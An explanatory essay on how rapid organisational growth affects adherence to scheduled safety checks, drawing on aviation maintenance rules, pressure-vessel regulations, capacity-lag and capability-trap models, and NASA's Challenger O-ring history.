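# How rapid organisational growth affects adherence to scheduled safety checks

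## What counts as growth, a scheduled check and a lapse

A scheduled safety check is an inspection, test, review or recertification that a rule or plan requires at a set interval or before a specified event. Airlines inspect aircraft after a set number of flight hours, factories examine boilers after a set number of months, navies certify crews, and some developers of AI models have promised to evaluate a model before releasing it. Adherence is how far an organisation does these checks on time, in full and on everything they should cover. Regulators, accident investigators and researchers have had reason to ask whether and how fast growth lowers adherence.

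Rapid growth could plausibly either reduce or improve adherence to scheduled safety checks, because it brings both strain and money. An airline that doubles its fleet has roughly twice as many aircraft to inspect, and it can lease an aircraft faster than it can train an inspector (a delay known as capacity lag). Its managers have promised new routes by certain dates, which creates production pressure that competes with safety work for time and funds. But the airline also has more revenue, so it can build a second hangar, buy software that tracks every due date, and fly younger aircraft that probably have fewer defects, while a shrinking rival lays off inspectors. Which effect is stronger may well depend on how fast the airline grows and whether the new money goes to the teams that do the checks.

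### Three ordinary checks and who performs them

An airline's maintenance schedule sets out what to maintain, how and when. Intervals can be measured in calendar time, flight hours or flight cycles (a cycle is one take-off and landing). Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules explained in *Air Carrier Maintenance Programs* (2016), the airline is primarily responsible for all of this work, even when it pays an outside repair station to do it. If doing a task wrongly could endanger the flight, someone other than the mechanic who did the work must inspect it. The FAA authorises the schedule and can order changes when the airline fails to correct a deficiency. The same maintenance rules apply whether an operator has one aeroplane or 900.

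A pressure vessel, such as a steam boiler or a tank of compressed air, stores energy that a rupture would release at once. In Great Britain, *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* require the user to have a "competent person" examine the system within the intervals set by a written scheme. The examiner's report gives a date after which the user may not run the system without another examination. If the competent person is an employee, they should be independent of the organisation's operating functions and have the authority to stop the equipment, according to the Health and Safety Executive's guidance page *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)*.

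Naval Surface Force Pacific's *Rewarding a culture of excellence, ships' crews can now earn certification early* (2019) describes how specialist groups from outside a US Navy ship train its crew and assess it at certification events. Since a revision of the training manual in late 2018, a crew can certify as soon as it meets the standard instead of waiting for its place in the timetable. Civil pilots have a stricter schedule. The eCFR's *Crewmember Testing Requirements* requires pilots at US commuter and on-demand operators to pass a competency check about every 12 months, and pilots in command who fly on instruments to pass another about every six. The FAA or a check pilot it has authorised gives the test.

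The boiler examination and the pilot's competency check have time-based triggers, because they fall due after a set period or amount of use. One of the Navy's assessments has an event-based trigger, since it establishes that a ship can safely light off (start up) and run its engineering plant. A growing organisation can keep operating while a time-based check is overdue, unless a rule prevents it. But an event-based check has to happen before the organisation can do something it wants to do, so pressure to meet a date falls on the check itself.

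Regulators also inspect, with their own staff and work programmes. The FAA lists surveillance of all areas of air commerce among its significant duties. Its inspectors look at how an airline runs its maintenance but do not do the maintenance checks for it. An airline can therefore be up to date with its own checks or behind on them, however often FAA inspectors visit. Staffing is also separate. An FAA notice (2011) recorded that many field offices, which had run their own programmes of required and planned inspections, had moved inspectors to a newer oversight system because it needed more people. An airline that grows adds to the work of the FAA's inspectors, but its managers have no say in how many inspectors the FAA hires.

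### Five forms of lapse

An organisation can fall short of its schedule in several ways, and they leave different traces. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form of lapse | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed check | A check falls due and nobody does it. | A ferry crew owes a lifeboat drill in March and sails all year without one. |
| Late check | Someone does the check after its due date. | An examiner inspects a boiler in June that was due in April. |
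| Thinned check | Staff record the check as done but give it less time, skill or depth than intended. | A mechanic signs off a two-hour wing inspection after twenty minutes with a torch. |
| Interval extension | A formal change lengthens the time allowed between checks. | An airline moves an inspection from every 500 flight hours to every 700. |
| Coverage gap | Nobody extends the existing checks to a new site, system or activity. | A factory installs a second air tank and never enters it in the examination schedule. |

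The number of overdue checks on a given day is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't separate late checks from missed ones. A check that is three weeks overdue on the day of the count might end up late or missed, and one completed late the day before isn't counted. A careful analyst would want the due date and completion date of every check.

Whether a check counts as late also depends on the rule. Under the eCFR provisions for commuter crews, a check that a pilot completes in the calendar month before or after the month it is due counts as done in the due month. An operator could run every June check at the end of July and report perfect adherence. The British pressure regulations allow something similar on stricter terms. The user and the competent person can agree in writing to postpone an examination once, if the delay creates no danger and the user notifies the enforcing authority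 before the original date. This extends the interval for that one examination, so the vessel never appears as overdue.

The count misses thinned checks because they are recorded as done. The FAA points out that maintenance work is intangible once it is over, and that reviewing the records is often the only direct way to establish that someone did it. The status records that an airline must keep list each inspection, its interval, the time since the last one and the time left until the next, but not how long the mechanic spent or how hard they looked. Intentionally falsifying a maintenance record is a crime in the United States, but a thinned check need not involve a lie. The mechanic may sincerely think twenty minutes is enough, particularly if everyone in the hangar has done it that way for years without an accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this drift normalisation of deviance.

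Equipment in a coverage gap has no due date, so its checks cannot become overdue. Britain's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* try to prevent such gaps by forbidding the user to operate a system without a written scheme that identifies all protective devices and every vessel, pipeline and part of the pipework in which a defect may cause danger. HSE's *Written schemes of examination* (2012) reminds owners that they must both have a suitable scheme and ensure that someone examines the system under it. A company that buys a second factory can correctly complete every listed examination and still miss equipment that should be on the list.

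An interval extension also keeps items off the overdue list, but it may be justified. Nobody has operating data on a new aircraft type when it enters service, so working groups set the first intervals from knowledge of the design and their best judgement, as the FAA explains. Experience in service then has to confirm or correct them, and some will turn out too short. The agency warns that "more maintenance is not always a good idea" and expects airlines to justify checking more often as they would any other change. A mechanic who opens up a working system may put it back together wrong.

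The FAA's *AC 120-17B* (2018) describes how an airline with an authorised reliability programme may lengthen an interval without asking the agency first. The data must represent the whole fleet, including aircraft with unusually high or low use. An airline that uses the manufacturer's revised recommendations may not adopt only those that support longer intervals. To test whether past checks are informative, the analyst calculates each task's yield, which is the interval at which a mechanic actually did the task divided by the scheduled interval. A task scheduled at 7,500 hours and done at 7,100 has a yield of 94.7%. Yields in the data should average at least 90%, with none below 80%, because a clean result at 4,000 hours is weak evidence of the part's condition at 7,500 hours or later. The airline may not use this process to extend certain safety limits. After a change, the programme should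 keep monitoring whether the schedule works.

A fast-growing airline acting in good faith could struggle to meet these conditions, because many of its aircraft may be too new to have undergone the task even once. The schedule alone doesn't show whether an airline extended an interval because years of findings supported the change or because the hangar was full. Either extension reduces the number of checks due, and outsiders seldom have the analysis needed to tell them apart.

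### Growth and what people confuse with it

Growth means an increase in an organisation's fleet, staff, output or sites. Eurostat's *High-growth enterprise* (2024) defines a high-growth enterprise as one whose employees or turnover grow by more than 20% a year on average over three years, which compounds to at least 73%. A looser definition, which the OECD also uses, sets the threshold at 10% a year for firms that start with at least ten employees, which compounds to about 33%. Both thresholds are statistical conventions for classifying firms, and neither marks a point at which checks begin to slip. Turnover is a particularly poor guide to the number of checks due, because an airline can increase its turnover by raising fares without having any more inspections to do. Counts of aircraft, vessels, crews and sites track the number of checks much better.

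A higher operating tempo differs from growth in that the same aircraft and crews do more work. Output rises, and checks scheduled by use come due more often. An aircraft that flies 250 hours a month reaches a 500-hour inspection every two months, but at 375 hours a month it reaches one about every 40 days. Calendar checks come due as often as before, but finding a free day for them becomes harder. Growth and tempo often rise together, as when an airline sells tickets for aircraft that have not arrived yet. A researcher who measures only passengers carried can't tell which of the two caused missed checks.

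Cost cutting means spending less on the same operation, and a company can do it while growing, shrinking or staying the same size. Financial distress means trouble paying the bills. It can accompany rapid growth when a firm has borrowed heavily to expand, but many growing firms have ample cash. US aviation authorities treat finance and growth separately. The FAA's *Evaluation of a Certificate Holder’s Management of Significant Changes* (2020) lists one decision aid (a tool that helps inspectors decide where to look more closely) for financial condition and another for rapid growth or downsizing. A recommendation to the FAA in the *Audit Reports* of the US Transportation Department's inspector general also lists financial distress separately from "rapid growth or downsizing". *FAA Oversight Financially Distressed Carriers*, a staff report for the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers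 finances alone and reviews research on whether an airline's financial health is related to its safety.

A tool that covers both growth and downsizing suits an inspector who wants to notice any kind of change. It is less useful to a researcher, who would want to compare growing firms with stable ones. If growing airlines do better than shrinking ones, growth could still be harmful, only less so than shrinking.

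### What an ideal study would measure

An ideal study would follow many organisations for years and record how fast each one grew, how many checks fell due, and how many its staff did on time. It would need the number due as well as the number overdue, because a backlog can grow while the overdue rate stays the same. For example, an operator that doubles in size might go from five overdue checks out of 100 due each month to ten out of 200, which is 5% in both cases.

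The number of checks due should come from an independent source, such as a physical inventory of the equipment. If a company has 200 pressure vessels that require examination, but its scheme lists only 150 and its examiners inspect 147 of those on time, it will report 98% adherence when the true figure is 73.5%. The study would also need a second inspector to repeat a random sample of checks, to catch any done less thoroughly than required, and a log of every interval extension with the reasons for it. It would have to run longer than the longest interval between checks, because a fleet of new aircraft may not be due for its first heavy inspections for years.

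The comparison group consists of organisations of similar age, trade, finances and tempo that did not grow. Researchers cannot assign growth at random, so even a well-matched comparison leaves room for doubt. A firm that skimps on checks saves money and may grow faster because of it, or a certain kind of management might produce both the growth and the skimping. Records from before the growth began would help in assessing both possibilities but would not entirely settle them.

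Much of the available evidence comes from investigations of disasters. Studying only organisations that had an accident introduces a bias called selection on the outcome, because similar organisations without one go uncounted. For example, investigators might look into ten airlines after crashes and find that eight had been growing fast. If eight in ten of all airlines were growing fast at the time, the crashes show no link with growth. If only two in ten were, crashes were sixteen times as common among the fast growers. The accident files can't distinguish these cases because they don't show what share of all airlines was growing fast. The missed checks that investigators find call for the same caution, since a team that spent a year going through maintenance records might find some at almost any company.

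Accident investigators can examine the failed part and question the people who signed for it, so they are better placed than anyone to expose a check that was done less thoroughly than required. Auditors reach organisations that have had no accident, although they may go first to the ones that already worry them. Statistical studies can include a comparison group, but researchers often have to use accidents or violations as the outcome when firms do not publish how many checks were due and how many were done. Researchers can use theory to decide which mechanisms to look for and what pattern each would leave. Measurements of workload, fatigue and near misses are the closest to the inspection itself. They can establish that tired people inspect badly, but other data are needed to show whether growth made them tired.

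## Capacity and cost pressure as explanations

The most direct reason to expect a fast-growing organisation to fall behind on its safety checks is that the work increases before there are enough trained inspectors to do it. How far behind it falls depends on its growth rate, the length of the training and its initial spare capacity. A small illustrative model, not taken from any published study, helps to put numbers on this.

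### A model of capacity lag

Let the number of checks due each month grow at a steady continuous rate g. Recruiting and training an inspector takes L years, and managers hire for the workload they can see at the time. Today's inspectors can therefore handle the number of checks that were due L years ago, plus a margin of slack s (0.2 means 20%). The number due L years ago was today's number multiplied by e^(−gL). Dividing capacity by the number due today gives the share of checks that the inspectors can do:

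share = (1 + s) × e^(−gL), with a maximum of 1

For an organisation that doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.693. If training takes six months, inspectors with no slack can do about 71% of the checks due, and those with 20% slack can do about 85%. At 10% yearly growth, with the same training time and 20% slack, the formula gives 1.14, so there is no shortfall. The table gives the share for other combinations of growth rate and training time, all with 20% slack.

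| Yearly growth | Six months' training | One year's training | Two years' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 50% | 98% | 80% | 53% |
| 100% | 85% | 60% | 30% |

Training time matters about as much as growth. A firm that just meets Eurostat's 20% threshold for high growth can complete all its checks if it can train an inspector within a year, but it misses a sixth of them if training takes two years.

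The share of checks left undone stays constant while growth continues, but the backlog grows. Suppose an organisation is already doubling every year and checks are falling due at a rate of 100 a year. About 433 checks will fall due over the next two years, and if new staff take six months to train and there is no slack, about 127 of those checks will go undone. If growth then stops, capacity will catch up with new checks within six months, but staff will have time to clear the backlog only if there is some slack.

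This assumes that managers hire for the present workload. If they hire for the workload they expect L years ahead, and forecast growth at a continuous rate f, the exponent becomes −(g − f)L. A correct forecast removes the shortfall however fast the organisation grows, so growth alone is not enough to cause missed checks. Even a poor forecast helps a lot. If training takes six months and there is 20% slack, managers who expect 50% annual growth and get 100% can still cover every check.

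Many checks are easy to forecast, since an airline that orders aircraft knows roughly when they will arrive and when their inspections will be due. But hiring ahead means paying inspectors before the new revenue comes in, and paying them to do very little if that revenue never comes. Managers under pressure to cut costs will probably be reluctant to take that risk.

The model leaves out overtime and contractors, which could fill a gap in capacity faster than training. In the model, inspectors also spend a fixed time on each check and skip any they don't have time for. Real inspectors might hurry instead, or take the time from other work.

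### The capability trap

Taking time from other work can make the shortage worse. Repenning and Sterman (2001) call this the capability trap in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They began their theory with two improvement projects at a carmaker and also draw on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, oil and semiconductors.

They treat the output of a process as the hours people work multiplied by the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Capability declines as machines wear and procedures go out of date. Maintenance and improvement restore it, but only after a delay, which can be a few months for a simple process and several years for a complex one. The trap then develops as follows:

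1. Managers want more output than the process delivers, so they press staff to produce more.
2. Staff work longer and take fewer breaks. When they have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance, for example by keeping a machine running when it should be down for scheduled work.
3. Output rises immediately, because the machine is running and hasn't yet worn out. Repenning and Sterman call this the "grace period".
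4. The wear eventually causes breakdowns. Mechanics leave planned maintenance to make repairs, which leads to more breakdowns.
5. Output falls below the target again, managers increase the pressure, and staff have even less time for maintenance than before.

Repenning and Sterman use an example to explain why managers don't notice that staff are skipping maintenance. The managers need six more hours of productive work per person each week. Under pressure, staff find two hours by taking shorter breaks and browsing the web less, and the other four by skipping training, improvement and maintenance. The managers see only the six-hour gain, so they overestimate what they got from extra effort by a factor of three and conclude that staff had been slacking. Staff may also hide the shortcuts. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meetings the "liars club" because everyone overstated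 how far they had got. If mechanics behave in the same way, their records will overstate the maintenance they have done.

The best evidence comes from the chemical company Du Pont. An internal comparison in 1991 found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, while its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Its maintenance staff then built a simulation of the trap and turned it into a training game. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants that had not, they rose by an average of 7%. However, Repenning and Sterman don't say the plants were chosen at random, so the adopters may have had keener managers to begin with.

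Repenning and Sterman trace the trap in the chemicals industry, where Du Pont fell into it, to cost cuts that began with the oil crisis of 1973 rather than to growth. A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, fell into it after cost cutting in the 1980s and got out while BP was reducing staff and trying to sell the site. The trap requires a target that people can't meet with the time and equipment they have. Managers can cause this by cutting the resources or by raising the target, and growth raises the target. Repenning and Sterman also observe that improvements don't last as long in organisations whose products and people change quickly, as they do in most fast-growing firms.

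The theory fits maintenance better than inspection. A skipped inspection doesn't cause wear, but it leaves any defect in place, and that defect may later need repair. The repair takes inspectors away from their checks only if the same people do both jobs. Outside examiners of pressure vessels don't have this problem, although a plant's managers may still refuse to shut a vessel down for examination when they are behind on production.

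*The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, extends the idea to the collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis, child abuse and the US health care system. Anyone who applies the theory so widely should say in advance what evidence would count against it, since almost any failure can look like a capability trap in hindsight.

### Shorter checks that look like productivity

Staff under pressure can also finish every job on the list by spending less time on each. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, studied this in a consumer-lending centre at a large British bank. They built a formal model of how staff and managers respond when orders exceed capacity, and used econometric estimates, interviews, observation and archival records to set its parameters.

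In Oliva and Sterman's study, staff faced with too many orders could work overtime or spend less time on each order. When they spent less time, the time they regarded as standard for an order drifted down towards the time they were actually spending, and it didn't recover when the pressure eased. Oliva and Sterman conclude that temporary capacity shortages permanently eroded service standards and reduced revenue.

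Managers might welcome the change because it raises orders per employee, which looks like higher productivity. If staff at a centre cut the time per order from 60 minutes to 50, each person can handle 20% more orders. A manager who plans staffing from the new figure will conclude that 1,000 orders need about 833 hours of work instead of 1,000, and hire accordingly. When orders next surge, the centre has fewer people to handle them, and staff cut the time again. The damage to quality appears later and is harder to measure. Senge and Oliva (1993), in *Developing Theory of Service Quality/Service Capacity Interaction*, found a similar pattern in insurance, where managers usually defined productivity as customers served per employee. Poor quality raised total costs, and managers responded by focusing on expenses and productivity, which led them to underinvest in capacity again.

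This theory predicts that scheduled checks will become shorter and less thorough while few become overdue, so the manager of a growing airline might be pleased that the same inspectors now get through more aircraft. A temporary surge in work is enough to shorten the checks, and an airline that grew quickly for a year and then stopped could be left with less thorough checks for much longer. Vaughan's normalisation of deviance offers a further reason why inspectors might come to think the shorter check is good enough.

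Lending is an imperfect comparison for aircraft inspection. Inspectors work from written task lists, and in some cases a second person must sign, which should limit how much they can leave out. But a borrower who gets poor service can complain or switch banks, whereas the people who rely on an aircraft inspection can't judge how well it was done. Thinning could therefore be less common in inspection than in lending, but harder to notice when it occurs.

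### Rasmussen's three boundaries

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tries to describe what happens when people throughout an organisation face pressure to save money and effort. He pictures everyday work as a point moving around a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, costs are so high that the organisation fails economically. Beyond the second, the workload is so heavy that people can't or won't carry on. Beyond the third, work is no longer acceptably safe.

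Managers push work away from economic failure, which creates a cost gradient. Staff look for easier ways to do the job, which creates an effort gradient. People keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the movements of molecules in a gas, and variations that save money or effort tend to survive. Together, the gradients lead away from economic failure and unacceptable workload and towards the limit of safe operation, so he expects work to migrate towards that limit without anyone deciding that it should.

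A scheduled check is an obvious place to save, since it takes time and money and usually finds nothing urgent. Rasmussen adds that well-designed systems have several defences against the same accident, so a lapse in one has no immediate visible effect. A mechanic who skips a check may be relying on a backup that someone in another department has already let lapse. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where people who separately handled ship design, cargo, passengers and scheduling had each tried to save money in their own area.

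Safety campaigns can counter cost and capacity pressures, but Rasmussen thinks they work only while someone keeps campaigning. He prefers to make the boundary of safe operation visible and give people practice in working near it. For scheduled checks, this might mean telling a mechanic how quickly a crack grows between inspections, as well as when the next inspection is due.

Rasmussen's model is mainly concerned with competition and technological change and does not treat growth separately. A growing firm with healthy profits might face a weak cost gradient and a strong effort gradient, while in a shrinking firm both might be strong. His point about time lags applies more directly to growth. He argues that technology now changes faster than management structures, and that laws and regulations change more slowly still. A firm that opens new sites or adopts new equipment every few months could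 change faster than the inspection rules are updated, leaving some sites or equipment unchecked.

He supports the idea of migration with court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. All four were disasters, and this selection on the outcome leaves it unclear how often work drifts without an accident, or drifts back.

Measuring drift as it happens is also difficult. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful signals in software operations are shares of a whole, such as the share of effort spent on each kind of work, and that the parts keep changing as systems evolve. Standard anomaly detection methods can then fail to distinguish a safe trade-off from a build-up of risk. Growth makes this worse. If a team goes from 20 hours of testing in a 100-hour week to 30 hours in a 200-hour week, the share spent on testing falls from 20% to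 15%, even though testing hours rise by half. Whether that is drift depends on how much the team now has to test.

### Dilution of experience

Inspectors go on learning for years after their training ends, but the capacity model treats them as fully capable from that point. A fast-growing organisation has a large proportion of new inspectors. If a firm with 100 inspectors grows by 20% in a year and loses ten of its original staff, a quarter of its inspectors (30 of 120) are new. If it doubles and nobody leaves, half are new.

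New staff also need help from experienced staff. In a hypothetical firm that has just doubled from 100 inspectors to 200, each newcomer might work at half speed and take up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. The experienced staff would then do the work of 80 inspectors and the new staff the work of 50, giving the firm the capacity of 130. A manager who judged capacity by headcount would think it had kept pace with the firm's growth.

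Dilution of experience might affect the quality of checks even when there are enough people to do them. A newcomer can follow every line of a task card without knowing where cracks usually start on that type of aircraft, and when supervisors are also new, there may be nobody to ask. Researchers have found higher injury rates among new workers, but injuries are a different outcome from missed defects.

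The economist Edith Penrose made a related argument about whole firms in 1959. She thought that a firm loses efficiency for a time if it expands faster than its people can gain experience of working together, because managers must learn from one another before they can take on more. Bort, Wiklund and Yu (2025) looked for this Penrose effect in employee reviews on Glassdoor, testing whether a start-up's growth improves employees' experience of work and whether the pace of growth limits the benefit. They found modest support where employment was growing and stronger support where it was growing rapidly, but concluded that the effect "may be less binding than previously theorized". Employee reviews provide little evidence about inspections, so the study is at most a reason not to assume that dilution is severe.

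### How growth could improve adherence

There is also a serious theoretical case that growth can help firms keep up with scheduled checks as well as strain them. Growth brings in money for inspectors and equipment, and it spreads fixed costs. A tracking system that is too expensive for five aircraft may be cheap per aircraft for 50, and a firm with 50 can employ a full-time specialist in a technique that a smaller firm needs twice a year.

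Larger operations can also protect their scheduled checks with proportionally less slack, because their number of unplanned repairs varies less relative to its average. If these repairs arrive at random and independently, the monthly number will typically vary by about five either way, or 20%, in a hangar that averages 25, and by about 20, or 5%, in one that averages 400.

New equipment can give managers time to prepare. If an airline receives 40 new aircraft in one year, and each needs its first heavy inspection after six years, the airline has six years to train people for that inspection. Routine checks begin much sooner, however, and all 40 heavy inspections fall due within about a year of one another, whether or not the airline has used the time to prepare.

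Growth also affects employees' chances of promotion, and Bennett and Levinthal (2017) argue in *Firm Lifecycles* that a firm's growth rate can therefore change their incentives considerably. An inspector who wants to be promoted has good reason to be careful if managers promote people for careful inspections. Repenning and Sterman found that most organisations instead rewarded those who rescued late projects or kept a failing line running. In such a firm, faster promotion would favour the people most willing to skip a check.

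The capability trap can also run in reverse. Fewer breakdowns leave mechanics more time for planned maintenance, and higher output brings in revenue to spend on further improvements. At Lima, the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, although maintenance costs first went up by 30% in six months. A growing firm with cash in the bank can absorb that initial increase more easily than a struggling one.

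*Limits to Growth in the New Economy* (Oliva, Sterman and Giese, 2003) describes online businesses that kept prices low and marketed heavily to build a large user base. A firm that follows this strategy has to serve new customers before it has the income to pay for that work.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating size and speed of growth as the same thing, when most of the benefits come from size and most of the strain comes from rapid growth. If both effects are real, adherence might fall during rapid expansion and then settle at a higher level than before. A researcher who compares large firms with small ones would see the higher adherence but miss the earlier fall.

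### Observations that would separate the explanations

These explanations can all be true of the same organisation, but they lead to different expectations about when checks lapse and in what form.

| Explanation | What records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity lag | Overdue checks are concentrated in trades with long training, and stop accumulating soon after growth stops | Equal backlogs in trades with short and long training |
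| Capability trap | Repairs increase some time after staff skip maintenance, and the backlog keeps growing at constant size | No increase in breakdowns years after the skipping began |
| Erosion of time per check | Few overdue checks, but less time spent on each, even in quiet periods | Time per check recovers once the workload falls |
| Cost and effort gradients | Lapses follow budgets and workload, in stable firms as well as growing ones | Lapses stay the same when managers squeeze budgets |
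| Dilution of experience | New inspectors miss more defects than experienced ones on the same task | Both groups miss the same proportion |
| Growth as a benefit | Adherence improves after the firm spends more on inspectors and tracking | Adherence falls even though spending has kept pace |

Capacity lag is the easiest explanation to test, because a single company usually employs people with very different amounts of training. If it takes two years to train someone to inspect engines and two weeks to train someone to check fire extinguishers, rapid growth should leave engine inspections much further behind schedule than extinguisher checks. Both teams have the same senior managers and finances, so general carelessness or lack of money would be less likely to explain the difference.

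Separating the effect of dilution from that of growth requires comparing firms that have one without the other. A firm of constant size that replaces a quarter of its inspectors every year has the same share of newcomers as the firm that grew by 20% and lost ten people. If its inspections are equally poor, the problem is inexperience, and growth is only one of its causes. Testing the effect of cost pressure requires a similar comparison, preferably one in which a firm's income changes for external reasons, as when world prices change a mine's earnings.

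The hardest case to interpret is a growing company whose number of overdue checks falls. It may have hired well and bought a better tracking system, or its inspectors may be rushing their checks. The time spent per check is weak evidence of rushing, because better tools can also shorten a check without making it worse. Only repeat inspections would show whether the checks were done properly.

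## Normalisation of deviance as an explanation

Work pressure can explain why an inspector shortens a check, but not why everyone in the hangar still thinks the shorter check is good enough. Diane Vaughan's theory of normalisation of deviance tries to explain such beliefs. She developed it in a 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The study was reissued with a new preface as Vaughan (2015), *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

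The process, as Vaughan summarises it in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), starts when equipment behaves in a way nobody predicted. Engineers at first treat the anomaly as an increased risk. They analyse it, find a cause, conclude that the equipment can tolerate the damage, and declare the risk acceptable. The next flight goes well, which seems to confirm their analysis. When a slightly worse anomaly appears, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design, so they gradually come to tolerate more damage, though each decision looks reasonable to them.

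### Five years of O-ring damage

Two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments, helped the shuttle take off. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep hot gas from escaping. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings.

Engineers first found erosion after the second flight, in November 1981. They calculated that the joint could withstand more damage than they had seen. In a chapter of a NASA spaceflight history (2006), Vaughan argues that accepting this first case set a precedent for later ones. In December 1982 NASA placed the joint in its most serious category, Criticality 1, for parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. NASA then repeatedly waived the launch restriction that came with that category.

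According to earlier research cited in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), engineers found erosion on a primary ring after 14 of the 24 flights before the disaster, including nine of the last ten. Damage was therefore occasional for the three years to the end of 1984, occurring on only five of the first 14 flights, and almost constant after that.

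In Vaughan's account, while damage was occasional, a flight with erosion was often followed by one without, and engineers believed each time that they had found a local cause and fixed it. Once damage became frequent, they saw it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. By then gas was leaking past the primary ring on many flights, and some backup rings had eroded too. Staff at NASA headquarters reviewed the problem in 1985, and the commission that investigated the accident later concluded that what the staff had heard was enough to require a repair before the next flight. Thiokol suggested that NASA consider the matter closed.

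Managers held the formal review for Challenger's last launch on 15 January 1986, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days later, engineers finished inspecting that mission's boosters and found erosion in one joint and O-ring problems in both nozzles. On 27 January, 34 people at three sites held an emergency teleconference because the forecast was about −1°C. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, but they had too little data to show how the seals would perform below 12°C. NASA's managers challenged the engineers harshly and pointed out errors in their charts. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer, overruled their engineers and came back to recommend launching.

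After the accident, two investigators who weren't engineers compared temperature with booster damage for every launch and found a clear correlation. The engineers already had the same data but had never made this comparison.

The 24 shuttle flights completed before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they might have seemed. A design that fails on one flight in 25 has about a 38% chance of completing 24 flights without failing (0.96^24), if the flights are independent. That calculation also assumes that every flight carries the same risk, but Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier flight.

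### Structural secrecy without rule-breaking

In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that the accident first looked to her like a typical case of misconduct, with calculating managers ignoring a known danger to keep to the schedule. She changed her mind after working through an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. She found that the actions investigators had called rule violations complied with NASA's rules, and she concluded that the disaster was a mistake.

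Vaughan still thinks production pressure was important. Engineers as well as managers worried about cost and schedule, which discouraged them from stopping flights for the long tests that might have explained the erosion. Following every procedure also reassured them that their assessment of the risk was correct.

NASA did stop flights for problems that engineers regarded as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, which gives Vaughan's view some support. But managers who cared only about the schedule might have done the same, since losing a shuttle would delay the programme far more than repairing a duct. The memos and risk assessments that engineers wrote before the accident are better evidence, because they had no disaster to explain away at the time. The engineers may still have left out things they didn't want colleagues to read.

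Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing what others are doing, even if nobody hides anything. Staff work in separate units, often in different places, and use specialised language. Senior managers rely on summaries, which leave things out. Rules that require wider distribution of information can make the problem worse by giving people more paper than they will read.

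NASA had tried to prevent this. Its flight readiness review had four tiers, and people from outside each engineering group questioned that group's analysis aggressively. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and reviewers relied on the engineers closest to each part to interpret the data. They could challenge only what those engineers presented. NASA's internal safety offices depended on the agency for money and could not run their own tests, while its external safety panel inspected infrequently. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was surprised that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference on 27 January.

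Structural secrecy is the part of the theory most directly connected to growth, because Vaughan expects it to increase as organisations get larger. The maintenance director of an airline with ten aircraft can walk around the hangar and see what inspectors are accepting. At an airline with 200 aircraft, the director probably reads a monthly summary that records how many inspections staff completed but not what they accepted.

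### The rising flight rate

The commission, usually called the Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its report to the pressures of flying more often. An early plan was for the shuttle to fly once a week. By 1985 NASA had reduced its goal to 24 flights a year by 1990, with 15 scheduled for 1986. The shuttle flew twice in 1981, three times in 1982, four in 1983, five in 1984 and nine in 1985. The Rogers Commission concluded that even nine flights had strained the system and that NASA would probably not have managed 15, because it had set the schedule without providing the resources to meet it.

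Spare parts fell behind first. NASA needed 50,000 items in stock by early 1986 to support 12 flights a year, but suppliers had delivered only 32,000. Managers had put off buying parts for years to pay for more urgent things, and in late 1985 NASA cut the orbiters' logistics budget by $83.3 million, or 29% of the programme's request. Technicians made up for the shortage by taking parts from other orbiters, as they did for 45 of the about 300 parts that Challenger required before its last mission. This doubled the work, and each removal and installation was another chance to damage something. For the time being, the borrowing kept the shortage from delaying flights.

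Crew training was close to its limit too. NASA's two simulators could train crews for 12 to 15 flights a year at most. Customers and officials kept changing what each flight would carry, and more than 20% of major changes came in the last five months before launch. Every group preparing the flight then had to redo its work, and the crew, who came last, lost training time. Forecasts in January 1986 showed that later crews would have much less training time than they needed. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that somebody would soon have had to ask for a launch delay because a crew was not ready.

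Retirements, hiring freezes and transfers reduced the number of skilled staff. A change of contractor on 1 January 1986 led many experienced workers to leave, and managers did not expect to be fully staffed again until the summer. Some employees at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. Staff were supposed to automate and standardise flight preparations, but had only the time left over from supporting flights to do it. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap predicts the same neglect of improvement.

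The shortage of preparation time was more directly connected to the O-rings. Challenger's formal review took place 13 days before launch. If that interval is typical, the time between one launch and the review for the next is about 60 days at five flights a year, about 28 at nine, and about two at the planned 24. Engineers can't examine the boosters from one flight in time for the next review if the shuttle is still in orbit. NASA had no rule requiring them to finish the examination before the review, and at the slower pace it had rarely needed one. The Rogers Commission called for a list of inspections that must be completed before any later launch. In this case, growth alone was enough to create a gap in the checks, without anyone becoming more tolerant of damage.

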